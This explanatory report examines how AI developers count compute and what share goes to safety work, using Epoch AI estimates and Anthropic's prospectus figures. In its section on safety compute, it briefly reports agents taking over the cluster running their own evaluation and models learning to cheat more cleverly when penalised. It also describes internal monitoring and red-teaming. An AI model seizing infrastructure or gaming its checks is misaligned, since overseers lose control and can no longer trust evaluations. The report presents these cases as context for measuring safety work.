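# How much compute AI developers allocate to safety research and testing

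## How an AI developer's compute is counted

Compute is the processing work that AI chips do. Companies that develop advanced AI models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind, have a limited supply. They divide it among answering customers, training new models, running experiments and safety work, which means studying, testing or reducing the models' risks. Published figures for the safety share range from about 1 percent to 20 percent, partly because companies allocate different amounts and partly because they count differently. They may measure compute in chips or in money, and may calculate the safety share as a percentage of all their compute or only of the compute used for research.

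### Chips, owners and tenants

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI chips as chips that do AI calculations quickly and efficiently but perform poorly on other work. These calculations are mostly multiplications and additions on very large tables of numbers. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists the best-known examples as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a large data centre holds hundreds of thousands of them.

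OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. They rent them from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, mainly because building data centres is so expensive. The largest developers now plan infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), this is far more than their profits and possibly more than they could raise themselves. Big technology companies have the capital, and Epoch AI calculates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

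*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the risks of renting compute in its S-1, the prospectus a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it, so they could put their own need for chips first. Anthropic spreads its work over several suppliers and chip types, and around September 2026 it began signing leases for data centres that partners will set up and run for it. SpaceX owns the two Colossus data centres near Memphis, built up for its AI unit SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and in 2026 it began renting part of them to outside companies, including Anthropic. Counting compute by owner therefore gives different results from counting it by user. The count by user is the relevant one for studying how a developer divides its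 compute.

### What the chips work on

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, gets the most public attention. Before it, developers do many smaller experimental runs to test a design or a mixture of data, and most of these never reach a customer. Developers also use chips to generate data, by having existing models write or filter the text, problems and solutions from which later models learn. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training process adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. Much of that work consists of running the model, so at the chip level it looks much like serving, which means running finished models to answer customers.

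The newest large item is internal use, in which staff and agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) run the company's own models to write code and analyse results. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month in the period before October 2026.

R&D compute includes research, experiments, data generation and training, but the boundary of the category is unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) explains that Anthropic's accounts put internal use of Claude under R&D, although some of that use, such as an employee asking Claude to draft a memo, is something a customer could also do. For training, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a project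 uses upstream of the final system. A figure for the final run alone leaves out the experiments that made it possible.

Safety work can run on the same chips as a developer's other work. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and a chip that serves customers in the afternoon can run an experiment at night. Someone inside the company therefore has to label the jobs to measure the share used for safety, because outsiders can't work it out by counting buildings.

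### Four units for one fleet

The simplest unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip used or rented for one hour. But an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one that does two or three times as much computation.

The H100-equivalent (H100e) corrects for this by expressing every chip as a number of Nvidia H100s, a Hopper model. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion, then multiplying by the number of chips. A TPUv7, one of Google's recent chips, equals about 2.3 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2, which can perform 1,299 trillion operations per second, equals about 0.66.

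These are rated specifications, and real workloads rarely reach them. The unit also suits training better than serving. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* calls processing performance most directly relevant to training but still a strong proxy for serving. That proxy has weakened, because serving speed also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, puts one-year growth at 4.6 times for the capacity to serve AI agents and 2.6 times for 8-bit compute.

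Companies more often disclose electric power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). A power figure can refer to the computing equipment alone (IT power) or to the whole facility, including cooling and electrical losses, which typically draws 1.1 to 1.7 times as much. Power also understates growth in compute, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI reported 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the same fleet quadrupled each year when measured in H100 equivalents.

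Company accounts report spending on compute in dollars. The price of compute depends on the chip, the length of the contract, the date and whether the user pays a cloud provider's profit margin. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites survey prices from August 2025 of $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200, a common Blackwell chip, and estimates that Google's own TPUs may cost Google less than $1 per H100e-hour.

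Two real fleets show how much a comparison can depend on the unit. Colossus 1 holds 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips. Google has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs, presumably Blackwells, from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. Using Epoch AI's conversion factors, the table counts each Hopper chip as 1 H100e and 1,453 watts of IT power, and each Blackwell as about 2.53 H100e and 2,090 watts.

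| Unit | Colossus 1 | Google's rental from SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 230,000 | 110,000 |
| Chip-hours in a year | 2.0 billion | 1.0 billion |
| H100-equivalents | about 276,000 | about 280,000 |
| IT power | about 353 MW | about 230 MW |
| Dollars in a year | $3.1–3.9 billion at 2025 market rates | $11.0 billion at the contract price |

The two fleets are nearly the same size in H100e, but Google's has half as many chips, draws two-thirds as much power, and costs about three times as much. The cost difference comes almost entirely from price, since Google will pay about $4.50 per H100e-hour, while the 2025 surveys imply $1.30 to $1.60.

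Depending on the unit, a developer can accurately report different shares of compute for the same allocation, as well as different totals. Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s and 90,000 GB200s and gives its safety researchers all of the older chips. They then have 10 percent of the chip-hours, 7 percent of the power, and 4 percent of the compute measured in H100e or in dollars at the 2025 prices.

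### How much compute the largest developers have

In September 2026, Epoch AI published the most complete estimates of AI developers' compute, for the end of 2025. They cover the compute that five US developers used for all research, training and serving. Compute counts as used if it was available for use, so the totals include chips that were idle at times.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
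|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | OpenAI's own figure of 1.9 GW |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chip stock and a guess at DeepMind's part of it |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | An OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 GW |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chip stock and a guess at the lab's part of it |
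| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements about Colossus |

The ranges come from simulations that draw each uncertain input many times and combine the draws. Their width depends on what each company has disclosed. For OpenAI, the biggest uncertainty is whether 1.9 GW refers to facility power or IT power. If it is facility power, the estimate falls to just over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks IT power is much more likely, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the estimate that assumes IT power.

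DeepMind's figure depends on more estimates. Google owned about 5 million H100e of chips, of which perhaps 69 percent were installed and running. DeepMind may have had 46 percent of those, but its share could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The range is wide because Google has said only that around half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, which includes both outside customers and companies paying to use DeepMind's own Gemini models. Meta's compute is also hard to divide, because the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram may use half of its chips. For SpaceXAI, Epoch AI's detailed model gives a median of 635,000, slightly higher than the announced figure, with a range of 587,000 to 787,000.

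Anthropic's figure relies on a rival's estimate, and the comparison with OpenAI again depends on the unit. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 74 percent as much power as OpenAI and 68 percent as many H100e, but its reported cloud bill for the year was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips may explain part of the gap. Timing may also contribute, because a bill covers twelve months and a capacity figure describes one day. A company that added most of its chips late in the year would have a small bill relative to its year-end capacity.

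When a cloud provider sells access to a developer's model, it is also unclear which company's total should include the compute. Anthropic pays for the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve Claude to their own customers, and Epoch AI counts them as Anthropic's. OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent chips at Microsoft, and its total probably leaves them out. Including them could raise that total by up to about 25 percent. Either way, these chips are of little use to a developer's safety researchers, because the developer may be unable to move the chips to other work.

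Together, the five probably used less than half of the AI compute running worldwide at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

All of these totals have since grown. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, and Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's main site for Anthropic, in Indiana, gained another 200,000 H100e in the first half of the year. Those two additions alone equal about 40 percent of Anthropic's end-2025 fleet. SpaceXAI had around 1.1 million H100e by mid-2026, even after giving up Colossus 1. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending.

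### From a fleet to a share

A developer's safety share is the compute it used for safety work over a given period, usually divided by either its total compute or its R&D compute for that period. Companies and critics disagree about which work counts as safety work. R&D compute excludes the compute used to serve models, so the same safety work is always a larger share of R&D compute than of total compute.

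Safety's share of a developer's compute spending depends on whether it is measured against the total or against R&D alone. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, of which Tom's Hardware attributes at least $5.93 billion to training, research and internal use. A hypothetical safety budget of $200 million for that half-year would be 2.2 percent of the total and at most 3.4 percent of R&D. The two percentages would differ much more at a developer that used most of its compute to serve customers.

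The period measured matters because spending on compute is growing quickly. Forlini reports that Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which leaves about $3.35 billion for the first, and Epoch AI puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. If the hypothetical safety budget stayed at $100 million a quarter, it would fall from 3.0 percent of compute spending to 1.8 percent and then to about 1 percent. A developer growing at this rate would have had to triple its safety compute over those months to keep the share constant.

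## How compute is divided between serving customers, training and experiments

Converting a safety share of R&D compute into a share of total compute requires knowing how much compute the developer uses to serve customers. Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute. The best estimates draw on investor documents that reached the press and, since January 2026, on the prospectuses of AI companies that have gone public or plan to.

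### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to R&D and $2 billion to serving customers. About a tenth of the R&D money paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. OpenAI owned very few AI chips that year, so its cloud bills cover nearly all the compute it used.

| Item | Amount in 2024 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
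| Training compute | $3.0 billion | Press reports |
| Research compute | $2.0 billion | Press reports of $1.0 billion, doubled by assumption |
| Serving | $1.8 billion | Press reports |
| Final training runs (part of the first two rows) | about $0.5 billion | Epoch AI's model |

The press reports, in The Information and The New York Times, described documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year are projections. The documents listed $1 billion of research compute, amortised over "multiple years". Amortising spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so OpenAI had spent more than the $1 billion it recorded. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure. It then added spending on training, because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research. A three-year schedule would raise the combined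 R&D figure to $6 billion.

Epoch AI calculated the cost of the final training runs itself, starting with the models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. That period is a quarter later than the calendar year because companies train models some months before releasing them. For GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive of these models, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The evidence on chips includes satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. Multiplying the three estimates gives $130 million at the low ends and $1.2 billion at the high ends. The geometric midpoints give about $390 million, which would be most of the total for final training runs.

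For the other models, Epoch AI estimated how many arithmetic operations the training took, then converted that number into dollars using standard assumptions about chip efficiency and price. Some of these inputs are little better than guesses. The estimate for the video model Sora Turbo runs from 10^24 to 10^26 operations, a hundredfold range.

The main finding, that final training runs use a minority of R&D compute, holds even if the estimates are off by a good deal. The share falls to about 8 percent with a three-year amortisation schedule and rises to about 20 percent if final runs cost twice as much as Epoch AI estimates. The estimate of total compute spending is also plausible, since OpenAI had about $3.7 billion of revenue in 2024 and lost a lot of money.

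The remaining 90 percent includes data generation, basic research and every model that OpenAI trained but didn't release, however large, so it isn't all small experiments.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the calculation for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, in case OpenAI was unusual. Both companies went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses report R&D compute spending of $141 million for MiniMax from October 2024 to September 2025 and $216 million for Z.ai from July 2024 to June 2025.

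Both companies publish most of their models, which makes the cost of the final runs easier to estimate. Denain and Wu divided the number of operations in each run by the rate a chip could have achieved in practice, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. For example, an H800 (a version of the H100 made for China) can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At a quarter of that rate, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour.

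Final training runs accounted for 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the share to 12.2 percent, but that is too low because total R&D compute spending still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because the company reports the fees it paid to outside compute providers but doesn't separate out the R&D cost of its own hardware.

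These figures are also shares of spending. Chips do less work per hour during experiments because they sit idle between runs or when a job fails, so final training runs would make up a larger share of operations than of spending.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to put more of their R&D compute into final runs, since they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits that expectation. Anthropic has reported that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, which would have given it training material without its having to discover the methods behind it. Z.ai doesn't fit, and three companies are too few to settle the point. All three used between 77 and 90 percent of their R&D compute for something other than producing a released model, and most safety research would have to draw on that share.

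### OpenAI since 2024

Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that R&D and serving customers each took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Cloud spending that year was about $16 billion, so each half came to about $8 billion. Since 2024, R&D spending had grown by about 60 percent, while spending on serving had more than quadrupled.

For 2026, Epoch AI cites testimony by Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, who put the company's planned compute spending at $50 billion. There is no comparable breakdown of that total. If the even split from the previous year continued, R&D would get $25 billion, but R&D's share had just fallen from nearly three-quarters to a half in one year, so that split is a weak basis for an estimate.

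### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's accounts are the most detailed public record of how one of the largest developers spends its compute budget. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October and has since amended it. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), a Reuters report on an earlier draft, puts compute and infrastructure spending at $7.33 billion for 2025, about three times the 2024 figure. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) puts it at $9.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

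The filing reports three main cost lines. Cost of revenue is the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Research and development covers training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Sales and marketing includes the share that cloud platforms take when they resell Claude.

The compute cost of serving is therefore visible, at least for paying customers, but the R&D part has to be calculated because compute appears in all three lines. Tom's Hardware subtracted cost of revenue from the total compute bill, then subtracted the most that free access to Claude could have cost.

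| Part of Anthropic's compute bill | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

None of the three lines shows safety separately. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026), which draws on Reuters' reading of the draft, reports that Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research. Elsewhere, the company has published a safety share for a sample week, but readers cannot check it against these accounts.

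Anthropic's compute shifted towards R&D during or shortly after the period when OpenAI's shifted towards serving customers. Part of the difference may come from counting internal use as R&D, since a company whose agents write most of its code can spend a lot on internal use without doing more research in the ordinary sense. Tom's Hardware suggests another cause, that Anthropic couldn't get enough chips to serve everyone who wanted to pay. The shortage would then have helped keep serving costs low, in addition to each answer becoming cheaper to produce.

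Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that $5.0 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter costs came from compute under short-term commitments, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than similar compute under multi-year contracts. That is about half of the quarter's compute bill. The dollar figures don't show whether this more expensive compute mostly served customers or ran experiments. Serving's share of spending would be larger than its share of chips in the first case and smaller in the second.

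Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were $14.4 billion higher in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The total for the first nine months of 2026 was about $18.8 billion.

### Companies that own the chips

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX own large fleets of chips, which they have to divide between their own AI lab, their other products and, in most cases, outside customers, some of whom compete directly with the lab. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, so they don't face this choice.

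Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, but that figure alone isn't enough to work out DeepMind's share. The cloud half includes some use of Gemini, and the other half includes systems unrelated to DeepMind, such as those that recommend content. DeepMind's share of Google's fleet is therefore the non-cloud half, minus what other Google products use, plus what Google Cloud uses to run Gemini.

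If other products take 20 percent of Google's fleet and Gemini on Google Cloud takes 10 percent, DeepMind has 40 percent. If those two shares are swapped, DeepMind has 60 percent. Google had around 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, if new chips take about three months to install. The 20-point difference is then about 800,000 H100-equivalents, or two-thirds of Anthropic's entire fleet at the time. Epoch AI guesses that the other products use more than Gemini does on Google Cloud, which would put DeepMind slightly below half.

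The rest of the cloud half goes to outside renters. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, according to Rijo, and OpenAI and Meta have also signed cloud deals with Google. All three compete with Gemini. But renting chips to Anthropic earns Google money and strengthens a company it has invested in, which complicates the choice between giving chips to DeepMind and renting them to its rivals.

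Meta's figure is uncertain for other reasons. The estimate that recommendation and advertising systems use half of its chips dates from mid-2025. Later that year Meta shifted its priorities sharply towards frontier AI and began renting extra chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Both changes probably increased the compute available to Meta Superintelligence Labs, but nobody outside the company knows how much of either had taken effect by December. The boundary between recommendation and frontier AI work is also blurred, because Meta's recommendation systems are large transformers, like the models behind chatbots, and work on one can help the other.

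Much less is known about the labs inside Microsoft and Amazon. Epoch AI doesn't estimate their compute, but thinks they may have a lot. More is public about their customers. Microsoft's data centres ran all of OpenAI's training, research and serving in 2024, and Microsoft also used licensed OpenAI models in its own products, such as the assistant Copilot. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, based on audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron made public. Amazon's site in Indiana held around 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic at the end of 2025, and OpenAI is also an Amazon customer.

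SpaceX made the most abrupt change in how it divides compute when it rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) interprets the deal as a shift by SpaceXAI from reserving Colossus for its own models to offering it to other AI companies. A Mirae Asset analyst report, summarised by Tom's Hardware, offers a technical explanation. Colossus 1 mixes several kinds of chip, while large training runs work best when every chip finishes each step at the same time. SpaceXAI had already moved its main training to Colossus 2, so Colossus 1 was worth more to a tenant than to SpaceXAI.

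Since then the rental business has grown well beyond surplus chips. Anthropic is also renting part of Colossus 2. Its payments to SpaceX will reach about $3.1 billion a month when the full capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

### Who decides, and what pulls compute towards serving

Outsiders know little about who assigns chips inside these companies. At Meta, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took part in the decision, promising the new lab "industry-leading levels of compute" while recruiting researchers for it. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose, but that duty doesn't specify how many chips any activity should get.

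Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so it has to forecast both customer demand and research needs that far ahead. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview, describes this as a balance between buying too much and buying too little. Once the chips arrive, Anthropic can move work between them fairly freely. It uses Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips interchangeably, with its own software to direct the work, and Anthropic (2026) states that it both trains and runs Claude on all three. Few technical barriers therefore prevent it from switching chips between research and serving customers.

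The strongest reason to use compute for serving customers is the revenue a company gives up by using it for anything else. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic earned about $1.14 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers. A year later it earned about $6.84. These are averages, and the next dollar of serving might earn less, but Anthropic has said that customer demand consistently exceeds its available compute. At the later average rate, moving $100 million of compute from experiments to customers would have brought in nearly $700 million. By this measure, the opportunity cost of safety experiments, like that of any other research, rose sixfold in a year.

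Long contracts add to the pressure to use compute for serving customers, because serving brings in the revenue needed to pay for them. Rijo reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases now total about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, and about half of that falls due before December 2030. Anthropic's agreements with Google and Amazon require minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips.

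Cloud partners also benefit when more chips run a popular model. SemiAnalysis (2026) attributes a recent rise in Amazon's cloud profit margins mainly to customers' spending on Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling access to AI models.

Yet Anthropic put about two-thirds of its compute spending into R&D while paying customers went unserved, so serving customers doesn't always take priority. In the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that new models bring in usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, goes further and reads the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with Anthropic warning that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. On that reading, managers protect R&D compute from current customers' demand because it is an investment in future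 sales. That commercial reason applies to safety research only so far as the research helps the next model reach the market.

A developer can also put off choosing between these uses by buying more compute. When demand exceeds the capacity Anthropic ordered in advance, it rents more at short notice, at a higher price. It did this heavily in the third quarter, when its revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.71 and a $974 million operating profit turned into a $567 million loss. Short-term compute was not the only cause, since non-cash charges for a donation programme contributed $2.0 billion to that swing. Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near term.

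### Safety work inside the R&D figures

According to the prospectus, safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. The accounts don't show how much goes to each, because both are counted as R&D. The published costs are equally consistent with Anthropic having spent 1 percent of its R&D compute budget on safety in the first half of 2026 (about $59 million) or 20 percent (about $1.2 billion).

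Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's compute doesn't isolate safety work either, even with the final training runs excluded. Those runs include the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests as well as to write better code. A test for dangerous capabilities, run on an unfinished model, would fall in the remaining 90 percent along with thousands of ordinary experiments. Some safety work probably falls outside R&D. For example, a safeguard classifier that checks customers' messages runs alongside the model that answers them, so its cost may well be counted under serving.

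Anthropic's spending on R&D compute grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the table doesn't show whether its safety compute grew, or by how much.

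## What counts as safety compute

Deciding which jobs to label as safety work is hard because much of the work that makes models safer also makes them more useful, and some of it is an ordinary cost of running AI agents or selling access to a model.

### Seven kinds of work

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, has the strongest case for counting as safety work because its purpose is to reduce risk. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides alignment work into empirical research (designing and running experiments), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it) and direct work on making a particular system more aligned. The argument against counting all of it is that a model that does what people intend is also a better product. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*,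 a set of policy proposals from August 2026, predicts that most research will mix safety and capabilities.

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations to find out how it arrives at its answers. They might discover something that the model's answers conceal, which is a good reason to count their compute as safety compute. But understanding models better can also help a developer train a stronger one.

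Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes how companies set capability thresholds at which they should strengthen their safety or security measures. Without evaluations, a company wouldn't know when its models had crossed one. But an evaluation only measures a risk, and somebody still has to act on the result. A test of a model's hacking skill also measures its programming ability, so the developer might have run a similar test even without safety concerns.

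Red-teaming overlaps with evaluation. Red-teamers try to make a model or its safeguards fail, often by having another model generate thousands of attacks, so that the developer can fix the weaknesses before someone exploits them. The argument against counting red-teaming as safety compute is that software companies routinely test their products for faults, and customers pay for reliability.

Internal monitoring is automated review of what agents do inside the developer's own systems. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a monitor checks every action by Anthropic's agents before they can carry it out. A separate system analyses the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Monitoring addresses a real danger, since *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*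 (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. But the amount of monitoring depends on how much the agents do, and much of their work is building better models. A company that uses more agents for capabilities R&D will use more compute to monitor them, even if it does no more safety research.

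Safeguard classifiers, which check customer traffic for misuse, are also hard to categorize. They may prevent more harm in a given week than any research project, but their compute grows with sales, so a critic could reasonably count it as part of the cost of offering the service, much as a bank treats fraud checks.

Training that shapes a model's behaviour is the hardest to classify. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and to be honest, and this affects what the released model does more directly than most research. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the reinforcement learning stage that teaches these habits also teaches models to solve science problems and write code. To count only the safety part, a developer would have to split the compute by a rule of thumb, such as the share of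 training tasks that concern behaviour. The resulting safety figure could still include training that does not work as intended. Christiano argues that penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

### One week, five safety shares

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 chip-hours available in a week. Serving takes 400,000 of them, R&D takes 550,000, and the other 50,000 are idle.

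| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Serving: answering customers | 360,000 |
| Serving: safeguard classifiers | 40,000 |
| R&D: alignment and interpretability | 22,000 |
| R&D: evaluations, including red-teaming | 11,000 |
| R&D: internal monitoring | 22,000 |
| R&D: behaviour training | 33,000 |
| R&D: everything else | 462,000 |
| Idle | 50,000 |

The developer could publish any of the following safety shares for that week without misstating a single number.

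| Work counted as safety | Chip-hours | Base | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | 22,000 | All compute | 2.2% |
| Alignment and interpretability | 22,000 | R&D compute | 4% |
| Alignment, interpretability and evaluations | 33,000 | R&D compute | 6% |
| All seven kinds of work | 128,000 | All compute | 12.8% |
| All except safeguard classifiers | 88,000 | R&D compute | 16% |

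The highest share is more than seven times the lowest. Switching the base from all compute to R&D compute multiplies the share by 1.8, and adding evaluations, monitoring and behaviour training multiplies it by four. The 16 percent figure covers less work than the 12.8 percent figure but is higher because its base is smaller.

The 6 percent row comes closest to what Anthropic has described. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of the safety work in Anthropic's own sample week. That work also used 6 percent of R&D compute.

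Some combinations are wrong. For example, if the developer added the classifiers to the other safety work and divided by R&D compute, it would get 23.3 percent, but the classifiers are part of serving, not R&D. Idle time has a smaller effect, since leaving it out of the total would raise the 12.8 percent figure to 13.5 percent.

A broad definition also makes the share depend on things other than research. Suppose the developer doubles the number of agents it runs, and monitoring doubles to 44,000 chip-hours, with the extra compute coming from the rest of R&D. The 16 percent share rises to 20 percent, even though the developer has run no additional alignment experiments. The 4 percent and 6 percent shares don't change.

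### Defining capabilities first

The most detailed attempts to distinguish safety compute from capabilities compute come from people who want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute companies use to make models more capable. They therefore define capabilities work, and safety research is part of everything else.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) gives three conditions that a definition should meet. Restricting compute for capabilities activities should slow AI progress substantially, and it should still do so when companies adjust or relabel their work to avoid the restriction. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

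Westover and Sheffield point out that counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet all three conditions. They still exclude some work, so that companies can use the remaining compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. The exclusions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They suggest dropping one or both of these if the definition proves too hard to apply. Without the safety exclusion, even the alignment research in the example week would count as capabilities.

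Westover and Sheffield don't expect every label to be right. They consider it much more acceptable to label harmless work as capabilities than to label work that speeds up AI progress as something else. They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, so it is worth disputing the label on 33,000 chip-hours of behaviour training but not on a job of 50 chip-hours.

Erring towards counting safety experiments as capabilities work makes sense when the aim is to enforce a limit, because a developer that labels a large capabilities experiment as safety can make the progress the limit was supposed to prevent. However, a safety experiment mislabelled as capabilities work has to compete with model development for compute under the limit, and managers may cancel it. When the aim is only to measure the safety share, the rule gives a cautious estimate that probably leaves out some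 real safety work.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, have a stricter rule for mixed work. They count compute as capabilities if it advances capabilities at all, even when it also improves safety. Their rule applies when everyone agrees that a project helps both, whereas Westover and Sheffield's preference for one kind of error matters when nobody is sure whether a project helps capabilities.

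Larsen and Dean don't seem to mean "any positive effect" literally. A literal reading would leave very little safety research, especially if most research is mixed. When they define safety compute within a company's internal use of its models, they exclude only work with significant side benefits for capabilities. They also say that the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't use compute labelled non-capabilities to make large capability gains. So someone has to judge when a side benefit is too large.

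Larsen and Dean also treat non-capabilities R&D as safety research, but some of it, such as testing the layout of a chat app, makes the model neither more capable nor safer. Westover and Sheffield put such product work in its own category, which matters if the purpose is to measure safety as well as to restrain capabilities. Larsen and Dean keep safeguard classifiers separate from R&D. In their made-up example of a company's allocation, classifiers and non-capabilities R&D each take 4 percent of all compute, so counting the classifiers as safety compute would double the safety share.

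Anthropic used a looser rule for its own figures. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that when compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability. This implies that a project that helped safety somewhat more than capability could count as safety. Larsen and Dean would count the same project as capabilities if it significantly affected capabilities.

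Under Larsen and Dean's rule, the example week's 33,000 chip-hours of behaviour training would count as capabilities compute if the developer ran it in the same stage as training on science and code. That would leave 55,000 chip-hours of alignment, interpretability, evaluations and monitoring as safety compute, or 10 percent of R&D compute. If half of the alignment and interpretability work also improved the models significantly, the safety share would fall to 8 percent. Under Anthropic's rule, some or all of that half could still count as safety, depending on which benefit the developer judged to be larger.

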